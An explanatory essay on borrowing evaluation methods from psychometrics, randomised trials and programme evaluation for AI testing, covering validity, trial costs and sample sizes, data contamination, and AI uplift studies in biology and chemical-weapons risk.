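# Adapting evaluation methods from other disciplines to AI: cost, reproducibility, data contamination and safe testing

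## What AI testing borrows from other disciplines, and what the borrowed methods assume

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves, and how it affects the people who use it. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a system, companies to choose between products, and governments to decide which systems need closer supervision. Much of the work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text.

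The standard tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that software runs automatically on an AI system. Each question or task is called an item. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics, consists of short word problems, and a model earns a point for each final answer that exactly matches the stored one. Automated tests of this kind scale to large numbers of results and treat every model alike. Government AI institutes list these two advantages in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

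A benchmark score does not, however, show whether a ministry's staff write better briefings with a chatbot or whether a hospital's patients recover sooner. Other disciplines have worked on questions like these for decades, and their practitioners have moved into AI testing. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six traditions, whose contributors came from psychology, economics, the social sciences and safety engineering as well as from AI. The traditions often develop in isolation and use the same words differently. For example, a regulator who asks whether a system is safe to deploy and a firm that asks whether it can automate a task both speak of "capability evaluations".

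The argument for borrowing rests partly on the history of safety testing. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that drug regulators test in stages before release and then keep collecting reports of harm. A US database of such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in dosage for the group most at risk, males aged 12 to 17. The focus of safety testing can also change. The car industry first concentrated on drivers' errors, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe later on pedestrians and cyclists too. AI testing was much narrower. Fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system, according to a count that Weidinger and colleagues cite.

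RAND, a research institute, turned the same idea into practical advice in May 2025. Its *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) comp
iles practices from statistics, psychology, economics, biology and machine learning, and arranges them by the stages of an evaluation: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The intended readers include companies that the EU AI Act requires to evaluate their models because the models pose "systemic risk".

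### Four families of borrowed method

The first group of borrowed methods comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and checks tests of traits and abilities. Its appeal is that a short questionnaire with a theory behind it might replace a large benchmark. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* by giving 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then gave the models ordinary tasks that might reveal the same attitudes: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and advising on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so a buyer who screened models by questionnaire could have picked the worse one. Educational testing also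 belongs to this group and contributes item response theory, a set of statistical models that relate a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty to the chance of a right answer.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a group that receives a treatment or to one that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence of the treatment's effect. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) includes a hypothetical case in which a ministry pilots a language-model tool that summarises documents for civil servants. Evaluators can randomise who gets the tool or who gets it first. If the ministry will not withhold it from anyone, they can still randomise who receives training and encouragement to use it. Researchers also use trials to assess danger. In a human uplift study, they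 measure how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, gives the example of participants attempting biological protocols with and without AI help.

Programme evaluation developed in public policy and has three main parts. A theory of change is a written account of how a programme's resources and activities should lead to results, with the assumptions and risks at each step. Process evaluation examines how staff delivered the programme. Impact evaluation examines whether the programme produced the intended results, how far, and why. Impact can be hard to attribute. Departments often introduce a tool such as a website chatbot during a wider digital overhaul, so shorter waiting times afterwards could have several causes. For such cases, the UK guidance suggests contribution analysis, in which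 evaluators gather evidence from several sources on each link of the theory of change, then judge what the chatbot added to the other changes. This gives a reasoned account of causes, though not a precise estimate of the effect.

The last family, field and survey research, studies people in their usual surroundings or asks them about their experience. In *Reality Check* (2025), Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues argue that benchmarks capture only a system's immediate output, while changes in working habits or employment show up when people use the system in context. Weidinger and colleagues describe how such evidence might improve a benchmark. If monitoring after release revealed that AI-written code runs correctly but that programmers misread and misapply it, evaluators could add a test of the code's legibility. Researchers also put survey questions to the models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark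 of cultural values, uses an index that social scientists built to compare support for personal freedom and equality across countries.

### From a concept to a score

All four families measure something that can't be observed directly, such as prejudice, skill or quality of work, which social scientists call a construct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, adapts a four-level scheme from political science for turning an idea into a number.

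The running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept is everything people might mean by that phrase. The systematised concept is an explicit definition based on things evaluators can observe. They choose particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The instrument is the procedure for obtaining numbers, which here consists of annotators, written guidelines for them and a rule for adding up the patterns they find. The measurement is the resulting count for a given set of outputs.

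Evaluators then check backwards from the numbers to the concept. A colleague may notice that the list of patterns omits common slurs, or people with disabilities may object that it omits a pattern they know well, being called "inspirational". Both complaints concern the definition, so training the annotators better would not resolve them. An addition error, by contrast, is a fault in the instrument and needs a programmer to fix it. Wallach and colleagues want to separate these two kinds of dispute so that people without technical training can take part in those about the definition. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping, for example, gave crowdworkers only a loose definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as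 a stereotype.

Validity is the general name for what such checks are meant to establish, and a trial can have it in one respect and lack it in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes over a standard division from the social sciences. Imagine a trial in which junior lawyers draft contracts with or without an AI assistant:

- Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it claims to measure. It suffers if the graders reward fluent prose when the question was legal soundness.
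- Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment caused the observed difference. It suffers if lawyers in the group without AI use a chatbot anyway.
- External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks, systems and times, for instance for senior lawyers or for next year's model.
- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the numbers can bear the claim. With a dozen lawyers they probably cannot.

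Construct validity is the hardest of these to establish, because no true value exists to compare the score with. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a test looks reasonable (face validity), whether it covers the important parts of the concept (content validity), and whether scores predict related outcomes (predictive validity) or match behaviour in realistic settings (ecological validity, which the questionnaires in Jung and colleagues' study lacked). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics to illustrate two further checks. Convergent validity requires that, if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one also do well on the others. Discriminant validity requires that the scores also be distinguishable from scores for other abilities. If benchmarks on every subject ranked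 the models identically, the mathematics benchmarks would provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated on the same subject. A valid test must be reliable, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. For whole studies, reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data, code and system, and replicability means getting a consistent result from a new study with new data. Robustness falls between the two and means that a conclusion holds under a different but defensible analysis of the same data. In practice, a finding can have one of these properties without the others. Disciplines that lend their methods to AI testing have had serious trouble with those methods. *Principles and Guidelines* summarises research in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original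 qualitative conclusion but only 34% came close to the original figure, and effects in replications were typically less than half as large as first reported.

### How benchmarks fare by these standards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of benchmarks against construct validity. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

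Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", that have no agreed meaning. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the creators took all their items from convenient sources, and in another 27.0% they took some of them that way. This can make scores misleading. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on its problems is little evidence of how well a model handles large numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead on a leaderboard is due to chance.

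Some of these figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on judgement. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts often differ, for example, on whether a definition is "contested". The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse. The count of statistical tests, the most damaging result, depends less on judgement.

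*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of good evaluation practice, so a lack of advice does not explain the gap. The studies agreed that validity and transparency are important but gave conflicting advice on test design. Standardised tests make systems comparable, but they are less informative about use in a particular hospital or school than tests designed for it.

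### Whether methods made for people transfer to AI

UK government guidance supplementing the Magenta Book, the Treasury's handbook on evaluation for central government, states that the main principles of impact evaluation are "no different" when a programme uses AI. It suggests that randomised trials should be easier to arrange, because officials can switch access to software on and off for particular people, which they cannot do with a new road. The guidance acknowledges that AI tools change quickly, have effects that are hard to foresee, and may serve some groups worse than others. To address this, it recommends planning early, evaluating in stages and recording which model was in use.

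Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, reject a different kind of transfer. They compare a personality score for a language model to the reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm: the device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and the calibration gives the score its meaning. In the usual model, the answer to item *i* is

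*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait (extraversion, for instance), λᵢ the strength with which the item reflects it, αᵢ a baseline for the item and εᵢ noise. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance: people with the same ξ must have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If λᵢ is large for humans and near zero for language models, the same total score means different things in the two cases.

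Similar averages cannot settle the matter, because a respondent who mechanically agrees with every statement can also get ordinary human scores. Personality questionnaires mix statements such as "I am talkative" with reversed ones such as "I am quiet", and scorers flip the answers to the reversed items. On a five-point scale, a respondent who answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. The average is 3, which is within the range of human averages in one reference sample (2.89 to 3.66).

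Language models tend to show this pattern. *GYROval* summarises a study by Meyer and colleagues that compared 56 models with large human samples on 29 psychometric instruments. Before the reversed items were reverse-scored, people's scores on them correlated negatively with their scores on ordinary items, as they should (−0.69 to −0.82), while models' scores correlated positively (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, the tendency to favour certain answers whatever the question, accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation among people and 81% to 90% among models. A standard reliability check does not always expose the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which three models' answers had good internal consistency but lacked the five-factor structure of human personality.

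The evidence so far favours the sceptics on attitude and personality questionnaires. Defenders of transfer can reply that failing the invariance test does not by itself set machines apart from people, because human surveys often fail it too. The index of values behind *GYROval*, for example, does not work equivalently across countries, and its creator regards strict invariance as too severe a demand. But a correlation that changes sign is a far larger discrepancy than a shifted baseline, and the mismatch Jung and colleagues found between questionnaire and behaviour also supports the sceptics. This does not mean that every human test fails on machines, since an arithmetic problem has the same right answer whoever solves it, although the inference that a model reasons well because it solved such problems still needs support.

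Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who or what is being studied. In the trial of a document tool, the subjects are civil servants and the AI is the treatment, so measures of human work keep their meaning. In a personality test of a chatbot, the AI is the subject, so the test's calibration on people no longer applies. Wallach and colleagues take a sensible middle position. They recommend social scientists' procedure for building and checking instruments, but explicitly warn against "naïvely transferring" the instruments themselves.

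### Five shared assumptions

Even where the measures keep their meaning, borrowed methods depend on practical assumptions that people who use the methods in other fields can often take for granted.

| Assumption | Why the methods need it | Property of AI systems that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject or treatment stays stable | Measurements at different times must concern the same thing | Developers update models, and the same input can produce different outputs |
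| Participants do not affect one another | The difference between groups must come from the treatment alone | AI tools are easy to reach and share, including for people assigned to work without them |
| The test-taker has not seen the test | A right answer must reflect ability rather than recall | Models train on huge collections of text that may contain the items |
| Repetition is affordable | Reliable estimates need many runs or many participants | Large models are costly to run, and each new version calls for another test |
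| Testing does limited harm | A failed test must not injure participants or outsiders | Some systems can act on other computers, and some tests probe dangerous abilities |

These assumptions don't hold perfectly for people either. Pupils practise on old exam papers, and teachers in a trial talk to colleagues in the comparison group. Several methods for handling such cases also work in AI testing. For example, trial designers can randomise whole offices instead of individuals, so that colleagues who share tools fall into the same group. But AI makes the problems larger. A model trained on much of the public internet may have been trained on the test itself. This is a form of data contamination, in which access to test material lets a system score well without the ability being tested. Repeating a test has also become expensive, even without human participants. Weidinger and colleagues report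 that one run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised processors for the open ones, whereas older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours.

The remedies also interfere with one another. Researchers can keep the treatment stable by using one version of a model for the whole trial, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends, but by the time they publish, the public may be using its successor. Keeping test items secret keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from reproducing the result. Testing in a cautious simulated setting limits the harm a test can do but reduces external validity, because the system is never tested under the conditions in which people will use it.

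## The cost and speed of studies with human participants

Once a benchmark's items and scoring code exist, an engineer can run it on a new model the day the model comes out, and the main cost is computing. To test another model in a human uplift study, however, researchers must find, brief, supervise and usually pay new participants, because anyone who has already attempted the task has learned from it.

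For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025 about 16 studies with human participants, all but one of them randomised trials. They estimate that a rigorous study of a long task can take months or years from design to completion. One interviewee complained of reviewers who ask how a different model would have done, as if a trial were a "static benchmark that you can just rerun". The studies had a median of 110 participants, with a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. Nine were already public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. These figures may not describe the trials that developers run in-house, because 53 people were approached for the 16 interviews and only one interviewee worked for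 an AI company.

### What each step costs

The largest public trial of language models in a biology laboratory shows what takes time and money in studies with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The concern is that AI could teach these skills to people who want to cause harm. The 153 participants worked with low-risk materials on five tasks, including measuring small volumes with a pipette, keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA.

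Every task needs a pass mark that some participants will reach and others will miss, and such a mark is hard to set in advance. The team consulted experts and ran pilots but still had to change the marks. On the second day they added an easier standard for pipetting, because few participants met the original one and nobody could move on without meeting it. After the fieldwork, but before they knew who had used AI, they cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original, because the small volumes of DNA available limited how much participants could produce.

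Next, researchers decide what people without AI may use. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had seen alternatives ranging from a basic search engine to human experts, and the choice matters because a trial measures only AI's advantage over that alternative. Hong and colleagues chose ordinary internet access. To keep the group without AI from using it, they issued laptops and phones, blocked chatbots on the devices and on the network, and put the two groups in separate rooms.

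Recruitment is often the hardest step. Specialists are expensive. One interviewee wanted to study legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers cannot recruit malicious users, so the seven of the 16 studies that concerned worst-case misuse relied on students or professionals as stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from those of a real attacker. Eligibility rules shrink the pool further. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some without. The researchers wanted people with a little relevant education but not too much. They invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After manual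 checks, 527 were usable, about one in 13 of those invited.

Randomisation takes almost no work. In the biology trial, an independent statistician did it with a short program. Hiding the assignments from the people who judge the results takes more work. Participants had code names, two coordinators with no part in the analysis carried the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before measuring them.

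Participants then need time to do the task. The biology trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and participants attended 37 on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours of paid time across all participants. At an illustrative rate of $20 an hour (pay varies), wages would cost about $450,000, not including the laboratory, equipment and staff. That is about twelve times the commercial fees for the HELM run described earlier.

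Scoring can be cheap or very expensive, depending on the outcome being measured. Machines counted the cells in the biology trial, and an outside company sequenced the DNA within a day. Written plans need expert readers. In the Amazon study, two technical specialists and two specialists in security or terrorism scored each plan, and one or two more joined when the scores diverged. About a third of the participants wrote a second plan with AI help, which brought the total to roughly 700 plans. These required at least 2,800 assessments, shared among 67 specialists. Gupta and colleagues say this cost limits how far their method can scale.

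Publication adds further delay, especially for dangerous subjects. An advisory board with experts in virology and national security had to approve the release of the biology results. Fieldwork ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days later. The paper cites the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which none of the participants had used.

### What the biology trial found

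Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production) as their main measure of success. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

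The other measures lean towards a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). The team then pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the fact, it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison. It still makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025, though a modest one remains possible.

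In the chat logs, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why the benefit was small. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Leading models had outscored experts on written biology benchmarks, so anyone relying on those benchmarks alone would probably have expected a larger benefit.

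The researchers also expected more participants to succeed than did. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. A separate panel of experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. These errors mattered because expected success rates determine how many people a trial needs.

### How many participants a trial needs

The calculation uses two kinds of risk. The significance level is the chance of announcing an effect when there is none. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size when it exists. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the number of people needed in each group (each "arm" of the trial) is approximately

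*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI, *a* depends on the significance level (1.96 for 5%, counting effects in either direction) and *b* depends on the power (0.84 for 80%).

Suppose that 6.6% succeed without AI, as in the biology trial, and that AI doubles this to 13.2%. Then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 318

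per arm, or 636 people in all. Hong and colleagues had about 76 per arm. Their number was reasonable for the rates they expected: with their settings (90% power and a test that looked only for a benefit), the formula gives 73. But the expected gap was 21.6 percentage points, and a doubling from 6.6% is a gap of only 6.6 points. Since the formula divides by the square of the gap, a trial that is ample for the first is far too small for the second. By the team's own estimate, their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

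*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, to reduce false discoveries. This raises *a* to 2.81 and the required sample to about 539 people per arm. A laboratory that can hold 153 people would have to run the eight-week programme about seven times, compared with just over four times at the 5% level. If researchers adopted the stricter level without recruiting more people, the power of the 318-per-arm trial would fall from 80% to about 50%. This loss of power may be acceptable to a firm that wants to advertise a productivity gain. It is harder to justify when researchers are testing for danger, because missing a real effect could be worse than a false alarm.

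Most teams cannot run studies large enough to detect smaller effects. In the biology trial, the pooled model estimated a benefit of 1.32 times for the three core tasks together. Confirming an effect of that size from a base of 6.6% would take about 2,500 people per arm at the 5% level, roughly the size of the largest study in Paskov and colleagues' sample. A study of the median size, with 55 people in each of two arms, has 80% power to detect a rise from 50% to 75%, or from 6.6% to about 26%. These figures are slightly optimistic when successes are rare, because the formula becomes inaccurate. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned test with an exact one for this reason.

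### Describing behaviour instead of testing for an effect

One response is to run studies without aiming for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. An expert also helped participants who were stuck, so the counts do not measure unaided ability.

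Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for such studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to divide a task into segments, let everyone attempt each segment even after failing the one before, and record people's mistakes and how they use the AI. Their best finding came from this kind of observation. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Novices lost time over this, and the team saw a possible safeguard in having models refuse to give specific instructions for laboratory equipment.

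Ten people were enough to notice the red button, but they cannot show how often AI turns a failure into a success. The team's rule for choosing a sample size does not solve this problem. It sets the size of the AI group at one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance implies 100 people. But that is not the chance that AI helps someone succeed. And if AI made the difference for one person in a hundred, a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of including no such person.

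The case for description also depends on the assumption that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer from these studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators and designers don't currently need one, but Amazon did. Gupta and colleagues had set a threshold in advance of a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The model crossed it only for radiological attacks. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its content filter and repeated the test before wider release.

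A better compromise is to keep the control group and measure intermediate steps as well as final success. Hong and colleagues split four of their tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. The same people took the steps in sequence, and anyone who stalled early missed all the later ones, so the results are not independent confirmations. Still, measuring the steps yielded much more information from 153 participants than nine complete successes could.

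### Shared tasks and phased roll-outs

Several of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared libraries of tasks, so that a consortium could pay once for design and testing. The biology trial suggests that a library would be useful if it recorded how often unaided beginners pass each task, because later teams could then choose a realistic sample size before spending money on recruitment. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task which is both realistic and hard enough for people without AI would take an "immense investment", which is another reason to share tasks. But a library would not reduce the cost of wages or expert scoring, which grows with every participant.

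Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for each new release. They suggest running one or a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then building a benchmark that simulates those moments. If confusion over equipment is what stops novices, for example, evaluators could show future models pictures of equipment and score the instructions. Evaluators could then once again rerun a test cheaply for each new model. The benchmark would work only while the same obstacles remained the important ones, and checking that would require another trial.

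Another saving comes from companies' release schedules. One interviewee pointed out that firms often cannot give a new tool to everyone at once. If who waits depends on server capacity or geography, researchers can compare early and late users as a natural experiment, in which ordinary events divide people much as a trial would. Suppose that hospitals in the north of a country get a note-writing tool in April and those in the south get it in October. Between March and September, the time doctors spend on each patient's notes falls from 20 minutes to 15 in the north and from 21 to 19 in the south. If both regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the time in the north would have fallen by two minutes without the tool, so the tool accounts for the other three.

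The participants in such a study are real users, so nobody has to recruit them. But the method needs a company willing to share its schedule and data, and it fails if the keenest or most skilled customers get the tool first. It also reveals little about misuse, because everybody hopes the harm in question will never happen. Paskov and colleagues call the method an underused opportunity but give no example of an uplift study that has used it, so its value here has yet to be shown. Where an organisation controls the schedule, as in the UK guidance's example of a ministry, assigning early access by lottery is safer and costs little more.

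### Cheaper checks before the expensive trial

If trials are scarce, it makes sense to save them for products that have a chance of working. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues set out four levels of evaluation for AI tools in health, education and farming in poorer countries, and advise funders not to demand impact trials too early.

| Level | Question | Example |
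|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI behave as intended? | Experts score a pregnancy helpline's answers for relevance, empathy and completeness |
| 2. Product | Do people use it? | Developers compare how often farmers return to a chatty and a concise version of a coaching tool |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel or do? | Researchers check whether pupils with an AI tutor set goals and track their progress |
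| 4. Impact | Does it improve people's lives at a reasonable cost? | A randomised trial measures test results, health or income |

The first two levels can be fast because software is quick to change and test. Developers can reword the helpline's instructions, rerun the test questions and compare the scores, whereas assessing a change to the training of human operators takes far longer. Only a tool that passes the first three levels goes on to a trial. The framework's example of the fourth level is Letrus, a Brazilian platform that gives pupils feedback on their essays. In a randomised evaluation in the state of Espírito Santo, pupils with Letrus wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests than those without it. The state then extended the platform to all its schools.

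IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI*, a reply from a research organisation in the same field, argues that the sequence has a gap. The first three levels focus on the user, who is often not the person meant to benefit. A midwife may use a risk-screening tool perfectly and refer more women to hospital, but this saves no lives if there is no transport or the hospital is full. A trial would then show a failure but not its cause. IDinsight wants a process evaluation to be required before moving to the fourth level. The objection is sound, and a process evaluation costs little compared with a failed trial.

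The US standards agency NIST has some early evidence on whether results at the cheap levels predict results at the expensive ones. It comes from the ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which tests the same applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer typically runs scripted prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application fail. In field testing, people use it normally, in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, for three scenarios: discussing television without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning travel.

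*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives results for one application in each scenario. Trained annotators labelled 196 sessions, and 51 red teamers and 19 field testers answered questionnaires. The team converted these data to a 0 to 10 scale, where higher numbers mean a greater risk that the application is inaccurate or unreliable. The television application looked less risky in model testing (2.29) than in field testing (4.29), while the meal planner looked riskier in model testing (6.30) than in the field (2.80). A funder who applied the four levels strictly might have passed the television application and stopped the meal planner, contrary to the field results in both cases.

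Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the meal planner's field and scripted scores: users missed faults that annotators caught, the model handled single scripted prompts badly, or the scripts did not resemble real use. Their scores allow a partial check. The field score averages the users' answers (2.03) with the annotators' labels for the same sessions, so those labels must have averaged about 3.6. Users were more lenient than annotators, but the annotators also found much less wrong with the field sessions than with the scripted ones. The scripts or the model's handling of them therefore probably explain most of the gap.

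These numbers come from very small samples, and Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the applications because they had not measured the uncertainty. ARIA's plans refer to a ["large number of human interactions"](NIST), and 19 field testers did not produce that many. The design also has no group working without AI, so even a much larger version would show only how people fare with a meal planner. Showing whether they eat better because of it would take a trial.

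## When the AI changes during a trial and the comparison group disappears

Statisticians set out the logic of a randomised trial in the potential-outcomes model. Each participant *i* has two possible results, *Y*ᵢ(1) with the treatment and *Y*ᵢ(0) without it, and the effect for that person is

*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)

If a lawyer would need five hours to draft a contract with an AI assistant and six hours without one, the assistant's effect is to save her one hour. Nobody can observe both times, because she drafts that contract only once. If lawyers are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, the two groups are alike on average, so the average time of the group without AI can be used to estimate how long the AI group would have needed without it.

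The notation *Y*ᵢ(1) assumes that the treatment is stable and the same for everyone who gets it. It also assumes that other people's assignments do not affect participant *i*, since only *i*'s own treatment appears in the brackets. Drug trials often come close to meeting both assumptions, because the pills are identical and one patient's pills do not lower another patient's blood pressure. The method also needs people who will actually work without the treatment, because otherwise there are no data for estimating *Y*ᵢ(0).

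### How AI strains each assumption

Intervention fidelity is whether a study delivers the treatment it specified. A company can change a chatbot's model, safety filters or tools without announcing it or changing the product's name. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about designing a cybersecurity experiment around public models that could run code and install software. The same model later began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

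How an update affects a trial's results depends on who receives it and when. Suppose an assistant cuts drafting time by 30% until an update reduces the saving to 10%. If every participant works through both periods, the trial measures a saving of about 20%, which is a fair average for those months but describes neither version. If half the participants finish before the update and half start after it, the researchers may mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people. An update is more likely to occur during a trial that lasts weeks or months than during one that takes an afternoon in a laboratory.

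Control-arm contamination is the use of AI by participants assigned to work without it. If a fraction *c* of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment group, the measured effect is (1 − *c*) times the true effect. If *c* is 25%, a true gain of 20 percentage points appears as 15, and the trial needs about 1.8 times as many participants to detect it.

Spillovers can expose the control group to AI indirectly. For example, a lawyer without AI may copy a clause that a colleague got from a chatbot. Her result without AI, *Y*ᵢ(0), then depends on her colleagues' assignments, so it has one value if nobody in the office has AI and another if half the office does. Randomising whole offices limits this problem but reduces statistical power, because people who work together tend to get similar results. With ten lawyers per office and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the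 trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many lawyers to keep the same power.

In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which group they are in. People using a chatbot know they have it, and their expectations can change how hard they try or how much they trust its answers, which are called expectancy effects. Researchers can hide the group assignments from the people who score the work, but not from the people who do it. Enthusiasm for AI is a source of bias in a study of what a model can do, but it is part of the treatment in a study of what happens when a firm buys the tool.

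Skill with AI also changes *Y*ᵢ(1). One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected that someone who had never used generative AI would benefit little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Researchers can measure experience beforehand and balance the groups on it, or train everyone first, but the result will still be out of date once the public has become more skilled. *Y*ᵢ(0) can also change if people who have delegated a task to AI for a year get slower at doing it themselves.

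### METR's trial in early 2025

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials with software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the one that ran from February to June 2025. Its 16 participants worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the participants had contributed to them for five years on average.

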